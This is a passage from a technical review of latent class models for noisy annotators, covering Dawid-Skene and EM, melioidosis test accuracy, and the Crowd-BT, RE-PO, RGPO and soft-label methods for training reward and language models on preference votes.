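| False positives, reader 3 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The readers appear better at finding cases when they are judged against the majority, partly because each reader's own report helps determine the majority. Majority voting also cannot count a case that two readers missed. Under the model, thickening reported only by reader 1 has about a 27% chance of being real. The probability exceeds 50% exactly when two or more readers report thickening, so both methods would give every man the same label, and the model's benefit in this example is limited to the error rates and probabilities.

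Those error rates are uncertain, too. Only about 90 of the men were true cases by the model's estimate, and the standard errors for the share of cases each reader missed run from 11 to 17 percentage points. Reader 2 appears to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that this reader may have used different criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 may have tended to make the same mistakes. Estimating the model from three tests uses all seven facts, leaving none to check its assumptions. With a fourth test, researchers would have six spare facts to test how well the model fits.

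### The Dawid-Skene model

Different clinicians may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a latent class model for estimating each clinician's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. The model allows any number of categories. Walter and Irwig describe one of Dawid and Skene's datasets, in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five rated every patient three times.

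With more than two categories, sensitivity and specificity do not describe every kind of error. The Dawid-Skene model instead gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the chance that the annotator answers $l$ when the true category is $k$. An anaesthetist might put 80% of the patients who belong in category 2 there, 5% in category 1 and 15% in category 3. With two categories, the matrix contains the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. With four categories, each annotator has 12 separate error rates, so the five anaesthetists have 60. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that the number of annotations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of annotators times the square of the number of categories.

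If we knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the chance that an item belongs to category $k$. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of all items in that category, $y_m$ the answer of annotator $m$, and $A_m(l,k)$ the annotator's chance of answering $l$ when the truth is $k$. Then

$$P(k \mid y_1,\dots,y_M) \propto \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(y_m, k)$$

For two equally common categories and symmetric errors, this is the same as the optimal weighted vote of Nitzan and Paroush. The product omits any annotator who did not see the item, so not every annotator has to label every item.

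We know neither the true categories nor the confusion matrices, but knowing either would help us estimate the other. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the two. It often starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. The maximization step finds the category shares and confusion matrices that best fit the current guesses about the true categories. The expectation step uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

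Suppose clinicians A, B and C each record whether 100 patients have a certain symptom. The first two columns below show the results.

| Who recorded the symptom | Patients | Majority vote | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 24 | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| A and B | 12 | Yes | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| C and either A or B | 4 | Yes | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| A alone or B alone | 8 | No | 16.0% | 11.5% |
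| C alone | 12 | No | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Nobody | 40 | No | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

(The four patients in the third row divide equally between A and B, as do the eight in the fourth.)

By majority vote, 40 patients have the symptom and 60 do not. Clinician A recorded it for 38 of the 40 and for 4 of the 60, so the first maximization step gives A a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 93.3%. B's figures are the same. C recorded it for 28 of the 40 and 12 of the 60, which gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.

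The expectation step then recalculates each patient's probability of having the symptom. For example, suppose A and C recorded the symptom in a patient and B did not. The probability that a patient has the symptom and receives these records is $0.4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.7$, or 0.0133. The probability that a patient does not have it and receives the same records is $0.6 \times 0.067 \times 0.933 \times 0.2$, or 0.0075. The probability that this patient has the symptom is therefore $0.0133/(0.0133+0.0075)$, or 64%.

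In the next maximization step, the patient counts as 0.64 of a person with the symptom and 0.36 of a person without it. C's agreement with the majority in such cases now counts for less, so C's estimated sensitivity falls to 67.0% and specificity to 77.8%. After many more rounds, the prevalence settles at 38.4%. A and B each end with a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 91.9%, and C with 67.2% and 77.0%. The three-test formula gives the same figures.

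The model's final labels differ from the majority vote for four patients and match it for the other 96. In those four cases, A and B disagree and C records the symptom. A and B are both more likely to record a symptom that isn't there than to miss one that is, so their two records together count slightly against the symptom. C's "yes" is too weak to outweigh that and the fact that most patients don't have the symptom. But the estimated probability of the symptom is 47% for these four patients, so their labels are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

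Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as slow but sure. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can get stuck at a local maximum rather than the best solution, so researchers often run it from several starting points.

### The mirror image

Even with enough tests, two solutions always fit the data equally well. The second swaps the ill and the healthy. If the first has a prevalence of 30% and a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the second has a prevalence of 70% and a sensitivity and specificity of 10% for that test. In general, the prevalence $p$ becomes $1-p$, each sensitivity becomes one minus the original specificity, and each specificity becomes one minus the original sensitivity.

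This reverses the sign of every $d$. The covariances don't change, because each contains the product of two $d$ values. The three-way moment contains the product of three, but it doesn't change either, because the sign of $1-2p$ also reverses. The model can group patients by their results, but the results don't show which group is ill.

Hui and Walter choose between the solutions by assuming that the established test is better than chance, meaning that its $d$ is above zero. Assuming this for one test is enough, because any other test must also be better than chance if its covariance with the established test is positive, and worse than chance if the covariance is negative.

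With more categories, there are more ways to swap the labels, and a four-point scale has 24. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) assumes that some annotators are reasonably well trained and do not usually mistake one category for another. *BayesPath* (2026) uses a version of the Dawid-Skene model to estimate how an AI system misclassifies images of tissue, such as by mistaking heart for muscle. It starts from the system's initial predictions for each image to tie the estimated categories to real tissues.

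For medical tests, it is usually safe to assume better-than-chance accuracy, since doctors wouldn't keep using a test that did worse. The assumption is less safe for annotators on a task that misleads most people in the same way. Five annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce the same pattern of votes as five who are each right 60% of the time, if the correct answers are reversed. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote will estimate their accuracy at 60% in both cases.

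### Testing the tests for melioidosis

Limmathurotsakul and colleagues used latent class models to study melioidosis, an often fatal bacterial infection found in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. The reference standard is culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's blood or other samples. A positive culture is good evidence of infection because the bacterium does not normally live in healthy people. But experienced doctors often diagnosed melioidosis in patients whose cultures were negative.

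The researchers reanalysed data on 320 patients with fever and suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Every patient had a culture and four blood tests for antibodies. Culture was positive in 119 patients (37%). The researchers fixed the specificity of culture at 100% and used the model to estimate everything else.

Five tests give 31 independent frequencies of result patterns, many more than the number of unknowns, so the researchers could check how well the model fit. A model that treated all five tests as independent given infection status predicted that 49 patients would be positive on every test, but 69 were. Only 298 of 20,000 datasets simulated from that model had at least 69. The researchers therefore allowed the four antibody tests to be correlated in infected patients, and 4,752 of 20,000 datasets simulated from this final model had at least 69.

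The final model estimated that prevalence was 61.6% (95% interval 54.4% to 69.2%) and that culture detects only 60.2% of infections (interval 51.7% to 68.5%). The specificity of ELISA, one of the antibody tests, was 73.1% when culture was the standard and 97.9% in the model. According to the model, most of ELISA's apparent false positives were infections that culture had missed.

The researchers then compared the estimated prevalence with evidence the model had not used. They followed the patients' progress in hospital and sorted those with negative cultures into three groups. Melioidosis was probable in 34 patients, nearly all because an ultrasound scan showed characteristic abscesses in the liver or spleen. It was possible in 83, because they improved on antibiotics that treat melioidosis or died before doctors could see whether the treatment worked. It was unlikely in the remaining 84,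 because they had another diagnosis or recovered without effective treatment for melioidosis.

The prevalence is 47.8% if we count only the definite and probable cases, and 73.7% if we also count all the possible ones. The model's estimate of 61.6% is near the middle of this range, which the researchers take as a sign that it is credible. But the range is wide, because the antibiotics also work against other infections and the possible cases are hard to classify. Culture detected 119 of 153 infections (78%) if none of the possible cases was melioidosis, and 119 of 236 (50%) if all of them were. The follow-up supports the conclusion that culture misses many infections, but it is not precise enough to show whether the true sensitivity is closer to 60% or 75%.

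## Latent class annotator models in reward learning

Applied to preference data, the Dawid-Skene model would give each comparison a hidden category, "A is better" or "B is better", and infer it only from the votes on that comparison. But many preference datasets have one vote per comparison, and a single vote is no evidence of whether the annotator is accurate.

Because different comparisons often involve the same documents, we can suspect that an annotator has made a mistake even if nobody else has seen the pair. If one document has beaten nine others and a second has lost to the same nine, the first would probably win a direct comparison, so an annotator who votes for the second is probably wrong.

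### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, turned this idea into a model called Crowd-BT. It adds one parameter per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model: $\eta_k$, the chance that annotator $k$ reports the true preference. If items $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

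The first term covers the case where $i$ is truly preferred and the annotator reports it correctly, and the second covers the case where $j$ is truly preferred but the annotator reports $i$. When $\eta_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. As in the optimal weighted vote, random guesses have no influence, and votes from an annotator who is usually wrong count as evidence for the opposite preference.

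The algorithm starts by assuming that every annotator is perfect, then alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities. As with medical tests, there is a mirror-image solution, in which all the scores are reversed. In a simulation where annotators were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT converged to the wrong solution and ordered 11% of pairs correctly. When Chen and colleagues instead used five pairs with known answers to set the starting reliabilities, it ordered 90% correctly.

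Crowd-BT was also tested on real judgements from a crowdsourcing platform, where 624 people made 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. The texts had known grade levels. With the same regularization, a Bradley-Terry model ordered 66.9% of pairs correctly when trained on majority labels and 68.2% when trained on every vote, while Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% correctly. Nearly half of Crowd-BT's improvement over majority labels therefore came from keeping every vote, without estimating annotators' reliability.

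The gain from estimating reliability can be much smaller. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared models on 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.17% and their own method 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain model got much worse while the best reliability models remained accurate. Developers who screen their annotators well therefore have less to gain from estimating reliability.

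Their method also models errors differently: it multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's competence $\beta_k$, so the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is $\sigma(\beta_k(r_i-r_j))$, whereas Crowd-BT mixes right and reversed answers. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator with 90% reliability gets at least one answer in ten wrong even on the most obvious comparisons, so that model suits misclicks. Multiplying the gap suits annotators who find close calls difficult, because the error rate at a competence of 0.5 falls from 18% at a reward gap of 3 to below 1% at a gap of 10. Shejole and colleagues leave reward learning for language models to future work.

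A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias reward estimates. But biased rewards can still produce the right ranking. If half the annotators guess at random, a comparison that careful annotators split 95 to 5 splits about 73 to 27 overall. The Bradley-Terry model then learns a reward gap of about 1 instead of 3, but still ranks the right response first.

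Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives an example in which modelling annotators cannot change how a reward model ranks responses for each person. The data come from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj adjusted the model's scores to each person's use of the scale, with one number for how widely they spread their ratings and another for how high their ratings start. This cut the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, but accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed at 68.34% because stretching and shifting one person's scores doesn't change their order.

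### RE-PO

Crowd-BT learns a separate score for every item, so it has nothing to say about a new response. Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, replaces the scores with a language model and applies the same formula to DPO and similar training methods. For each recorded choice $i$, a hidden variable $z_i$ is 1 if the choice matches the one the annotator would have made without error, and 0 if it does not. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and $\eta_k$ the chance that annotator $k$'s label is correct. Training repeats three steps:

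1. Calculate the probability that the label is correct, using Bayes' rule:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

2. Update the language model with the loss $-w_i \log p_i - (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)$, which treats $w_i$ as a soft label.
3. Set $\eta_k$ to the average $w_i$ over the annotator's labels. In practice, RE-PO does this gradually, moving $\eta_k$ a tenth of the way towards the average in each small batch of data.

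The table shows the effect for an annotator with 90% reliability. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the model towards the recorded choice.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Weight $w_i$ | Push under DPO ($1-p_i$) | Push under RE-PO ($w_i-p_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
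| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

DPO's updates are largest for the labels that the model rates least plausible, while RE-PO gives those labels almost no weight. Whenever $\eta_k$ is above one half, $w_i$ is larger than $p_i$, so a low weight weakens the push towards the recorded choice but never reverses it. The formula therefore does not support Cao and colleagues' statement that a low weight reverses the direction of training.

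The weight depends on the probability the model gives the label and on the annotator's estimated reliability, but not directly on how others voted on the same pair. If the model gives the short necklace response a 75% chance and all four annotators have a reliability of 90%, each vote for the short response gets a weight of 96% and the vote for the long one gets 75%. Both weights can be high because RE-PO does not assume one true answer per pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators can sincerely disagree without anyone making an error.

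Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability updates converge to each annotator's true reliability. The theorem assumes that the language model is already perfectly calibrated ($p_i$ is the true probability of an error-free choice) and that $p_i$ is not 1/2 for every comparison. In practice, the model has to learn $p_i$ from the same labels whose reliability is in doubt, and a split like the necklace vote could come from errors or from real differences in preference.

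Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, face the same problem with chatbot users who choose between two responses. They propose taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, because attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random. But a user who chooses it 60% of the time may be fully attentive, with the stronger model better in 60% of cases, or attentive a fifth of the time, with the stronger model always better. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to measure how often the stronger model's response is better. RE-PO instead relies on starting from a language model that already has reasonable preferences and an initial reliability of 90% for everyone.

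### What RE-PO's experiments tested

Cao and colleagues' main experiments use data without annotator identities, so they treat all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. RE-PO therefore has a single $\eta$ for the whole dataset, and a label's weight depends only on how plausible the label is under the model. These experiments test a way of handling implausible labels, but they don't test the use of disagreement between people.

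Cao and colleagues measure success with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, but LLM judges have other biases too. With DPO, RE-PO raised this rate from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's gain depends heavily on the settings. Its win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4% with every other value they tried for the initial reliability or how fast it was updated. Label smoothing, a simpler method that assumes the same small error rate for every label, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method.

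MultiPref identifies its annotators, so Cao and colleagues could estimate a separate reliability for each one. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. With a different LLM judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. These estimates measure agreement with the model, so annotators with low reliabilities may be careless or may hold minority views.

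On MultiPref, RE-PO is compared only with plain DPO, and Cao and colleagues do not state how they turned the votes into training pairs for either method. If DPO trained on every vote separately, it was in effect learning from soft labels, but if it trained on majority labels, RE-PO also had the advantage of training on the dissenting votes. The experiment also did not test a version of RE-PO with a single reliability shared by all annotators. With Llama-3-8B, RE-PO gained 3.3 points on data without annotator identities and 4.4 points on MultiPref, so knowing who cast each vote may account for little of the gain.

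### RGPO

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) stays closer to the Dawid-Skene model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one hidden category, the same for all its annotators: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Under this assumption, an annotator who disagrees with the true category has made an error, even if the vote was sincere.

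With three categories, each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix. The EM algorithm runs before the language model is trained, so the model doesn't influence the labels. RGPO then labels each comparison with its most probable category, dropping the comparison if that category is a tie. The estimates are poor for some annotators. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with reliability scores below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons.

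For the comparisons that remain, RGPO gives less weight to contested ones. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three chances of a correct answer in the matrix. Let $P$ be the share of votes for A, leaving out ties and counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's score. RGPO measures agreement as

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. It then multiplies the DPO loss for the comparison by

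$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh(s/\lambda)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 1. A unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators 0.59, and an even split 0.50.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark with an LLM judge and contains 500 difficult requests. The baseline uses hard labels from an unweighted vote of the annotators and drops ties.

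| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, plus weights for agreement | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels, without the weights | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| RGPO (inferred labels and weights) | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| DPO without low-confidence annotations | 36.08% | 45.2% |

The second and third rows are ablations, each with one part of the method removed. The inferred labels alone provide about 1.9 of the 2.75 points gained on AlpacaEval 2, and the weights alone add almost nothing. The question is whether the labels help because the model has identified the reliable annotators.

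### Other explanations for the gains

RGPO changes which comparisons the language model is trained on as well as their labels. The share of MultiPref's comparisons that are ties rises from 12% with equal votes to 29% with inferred labels, so RGPO trains on 7,424 comparisons, 19% fewer than the baseline's 9,177. Huang and colleagues list shorter training times as a benefit of the method, but the time per epoch also falls by 19%, so the smaller dataset is enough to explain the reduction.

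The model can turn a contested comparison into a tie. Suppose, for example, that 30% of comparisons are true ties, A is better in 35% and B is better in 35%. When one response is better, annotators choose it 75% of the time, call a tie 15% of the time and choose the other 10% of the time. When the two are tied, annotators call a tie 40% of the time and choose each response 30% of the time. If two annotators choose A, one chooses B and one calls a tie, A wins a plain vote. But the model gives a 49% probability to a true tie and only 45% to A being better, so RGPO drops the comparison.

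Dropping such comparisons might help even without estimates of reliability. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* presents a version of DPO that filters out the most ambiguous pairs, and proves that this improves its generalization guarantees. Huang and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation for RGPO's gains by training DPO without the annotations that people had marked as unconfident or as guesses. This filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. However, it removed only 4% of the annotations (1,712 of 41,844), and annotators can be confident about a comparison and still disagree. A fairer control would drop the same comparisons as RGPO and keep the equal-vote labels for the rest.

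Removing disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also tried using the agreement score $s$ directly as the weight, which gives a three-to-one vote a weight of 0.19 and an even split a weight of zero. With these weights, the length-controlled win rate was 35.54%, the same as for plain DPO. The best result, 39.08%, came from setting $\lambda$ to 3, which makes the weights nearly equal, between 0.50 and 0.66. Across the six values of $\lambda$ they tried, the win rate varied between 36.1% and 39.1% without a clear trend. That range is slightly wider than RGPO's gain. Since they list only one random seed, some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

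The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two language models, two datasets and three training methods, and the length-controlled win rate rose in all twelve combinations, by a median of 2.4 points. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. Training Llama-3-8B on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a relative of DPO, reduced its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below the score before training.

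HelpSteer2 also provides an unintended test of whether annotator identities matter. The dataset does not record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues used the rating's position in the list as a stand-in. They treated all the first ratings as one annotator's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on, which replaced about 1,000 people with six artificial annotators. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, RGPO still raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8%, a gain of 3.0 points, which is slightly larger than the gain on MultiPref, where the identities are real.

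Huang and colleagues argue that the positions capture real differences in how people annotate. They found, for example, that the fourth and fifth positions have larger gaps between the scores of the two responses. But only contested responses in HelpSteer2 have extra ratings, so if the list follows the order of collection, the later positions would look different whoever gave the ratings. Either way, RGPO cannot have identified the reliable individuals in HelpSteer2, so something else produced the gain, at least on that dataset.

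RGPO's experiments also leave out soft labels, which would keep the contested comparisons. The closest available evidence on MultiPref comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, who trained a Bradley-Terry reward model with the annotators' level of agreement as a soft label. Its accuracy on held-out preferences was 0.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary binary labels, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.179$). They did not score a language model's responses, so their result does not show whether soft labels would match RE-PO or RGPO.

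## Training on the full distribution of votes

Supporters of soft labels treat the share of careful people who prefer a response as a fact in its own right, like the result of an opinion poll, without assuming that one response must be truly better. If three-quarters prefer the short necklace response, a model can predict that share well or badly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators have legitimate reasons to disagree, developers should treat the distribution of votes as the ground truth.

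The usual training loss for soft labels is cross-entropy. Let $p_k$ be the share of an item's votes that went to answer $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. Then the loss is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided the annotators are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence between the votes and the model's prediction is zero only when the two match. For the necklace pair, the loss is 0.56 if the model gives the short response a 75% chance, 0.61 if it gives 60% and 0.79 if it gives 95%. The same loss works for a reward model, with $q$ computed from the Bradley-Terry formula.

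### One vote at a time

A developer can get the same result on average without ever calculating a share. Each time an item comes up in training, the developer draws one of its votes at random and uses that vote as an ordinary label. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p,q)$$

which is the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that the training updates also match on average. Suppose the model gives the short necklace response a 60% chance. The soft label pushes this prediction up with a strength of 0.15, the difference between 0.75 and 0.60. A single vote for the short response pushes it up with a strength of 0.40, and a single vote for the long one pushes it down with a strength of 0.60. Votes for the short response come up three times as often, so the average push is $0.75 \times 0.40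 - 0.25 \times 0.60$, or 0.15 again. The individual updates are noisier than with a soft label, and the extra noise is greatest on the items that divide annotators most.

Another option is to list every vote as a separate training example. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) note in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* that averaging the loss over an item's votes is mathematically the same as using a soft label. Listing the votes separately, however, gives more weight to items with more votes. In HelpSteer2, contested responses received extra ratings, so this method would give them more weight in training.

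### How many votes a soft label needs

A soft label is only an estimate of how the population divides. If a share $p$ of the population would choose an answer, the share among $n$ randomly drawn annotators has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If annotators are evenly split, the standard error of the observed vote share is 0.29 with three votes, 0.22 with five, 0.16 with ten and 0.07 with fifty. Three votes cannot show an even split, because the only possible shares are zero, one third, two thirds and one.

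These sampling errors matter less than their size suggests because they average out across similar items. Suppose a model is trained on a thousand comparisons that it cannot distinguish, each with three votes from a population that splits 75 to 25. The soft labels will vary widely, but their average, which is the prediction that minimises total loss, will be close to 75%. With majority labels, the average would be too high however many comparisons there were. However, a large neural network can memorise the label of each training item, and it then learns the sampling errors too.

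Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the way the network receives the votes then matters. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 votes on what each of 10,000 small, blurry photographs shows. One photograph of a deer, for example, received 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset and found that training image classifiers on the votes made them more robust.

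Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a network on 8,000 of the photographs for 200 passes and tested it on the other 2,000. For each training photograph, the network received either a fixed soft label, a randomly drawn vote on each pass, or the next vote in rotation on each pass. To imitate smaller datasets, the researchers also drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph at random from the full distribution. The table shows the average loss on annotators' votes for the test photographs, where lower is better.

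| Votes per photograph | Soft label | Random vote each pass | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All original votes | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With all the original votes, the differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. With the smaller samples, single votes beat soft labels every time. The evidence for each gain is weak, because it rests on five training runs and no gain remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that some of the gains are no larger than chance variation. But rotating through the single votes in a different order also beat soft labels at all four sample sizes, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

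It isn't clear why training on single votes would help when the expected loss is the same. The networks trained this way ended in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters matter less, and researchers often associate flatness with better performance on new data. Random noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the rotation, which is fixed in advance, works equally well. The votes do have to keep changing. When the researchers drew from all the original votes but kept each draw for 50 passes, so that the network saw only four draws per photograph, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

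A developer with a small annotation budget would do well to store the individual votes and feed them to the model one at a time, which costs nothing extra. The study doesn't show that several votes per item are worth buying. Its smallest sample has five votes per item, one more than MultiPref, and it tested majority labels only with all the original votes, about fifty per item, where their loss was 0.728. Soft labels from five votes had a lower loss.

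### Soft labels against majority labels

Comparisons like Peterson and colleagues' are confounded because new votes can correct an item's label as well as show how people divide, so the gain may come from the correction. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, some handwritten and some generated to be ambiguous, and trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

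Relabelling the ambiguous digits changed the most popular answer on about a third of the images. On images where the new annotators agreed, switching from the original labels to the new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and switching from those to soft labels added another 4 to 7. On images where they disagreed, relabelling added only 1 to 4 points and soft labels another 4 to 6. Soft labels therefore improve accuracy beyond the effect of relabelling, but comparing them only with the original labels would have exaggerated their benefit.

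The gain in predicting how annotators' answers split was larger. On contested images, soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' answers by between a third and 60%, compared with new majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that an average of six annotations per image is enough, rather than fifty. But their annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so six of their annotations contain much more information than six votes on which of two responses is better.

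Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on three tasks. In ChaosNLI, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item has 100 votes. In POPQUORN, they rate how polite a text is, with about seven votes per item. The third task uses 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many contested ones. The researchers trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained models and tuned the settings separately for each kind of label.

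| | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Contested photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

KL divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three tasks, an average of about 20%. The abstract gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for the photographs alone. Soft-label training minimises KL divergence directly, so some reduction is almost guaranteed. Accuracy, which counts agreement with the majority label, is a harder test for soft labels, and they improved it on only one task.

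Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 14 training methods, six datasets and six measures of performance. Soft labels clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure, and so did listing every vote separately. These simple methods also did better than most of the more complicated ones. A 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues, *Learning from disagreement*, also found that soft labels performed well.

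Eight of the ten exceptions for soft labels come from the 26 combinations that score a model against the majority label, and only two from the 52 that score it against the distribution of votes. Eight of the ten also come from LLaMA, the larger of the language models tested. When Kurniawan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and scored it against majority labels, soft labels clearly won in only 6 of 12 combinations. This setup is the closest to an ordinary reward model, which developers also usually test against majority labels.

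LLaMA sometimes did better when trained on separate votes than on soft labels, including on ChaosNLI, and training longer on soft labels did not close the gap. This is consistent with the results on CIFAR-10H. Listing the votes separately made the ChaosNLI training set 100 times larger, but drawing or rotating votes avoids this increase.

With only three votes per item, soft labels may not improve accuracy. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on soft labels and one trained on majority labels both matched the majority label on 69.1% of test posts. On contested posts, they matched it 57.7% and 57.9% of the time, respectively. Where annotators had split between hateful and offensive,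 the soft-label classifier was less confident in its mistakes, averaging 65% confidence compared with 71% for the majority-label classifier.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, report a more striking gain from soft labels. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. For instance, a tweet might demand jail for an official who made a vaccine compulsory, without saying that the mandate was wrong. At least three annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme, and two other people reviewed the annotations. Recall, the share of enthymemes that the model found, rose from 0.608 with majority labels to 0.706 with soft labels.

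That gain amounts to five more tweets, 36 instead of 31 out of 51. On the much larger development set, recall fell slightly, from 0.671 to 0.648, although overall accuracy rose on both sets. The two models also used different loss functions. Pastor and Oostdijk warn that the experiment does not isolate the effect of annotator disagreement and needs further controls.

The enthymeme study's soft labels also came from the Dawid-Skene model rather than from vote shares, so they express uncertainty about which label is true. The difference grows with the number of annotators. Suppose that annotators are each right 70% of the time, both answers are equally common, and the votes split 60 to 40. The Dawid-Skene model gives the more popular answer a probability of 84% with ten annotators and almost 100% with a hundred, while the vote share is 60% in both cases. The study is therefore weak evidence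 that models should learn the split itself.

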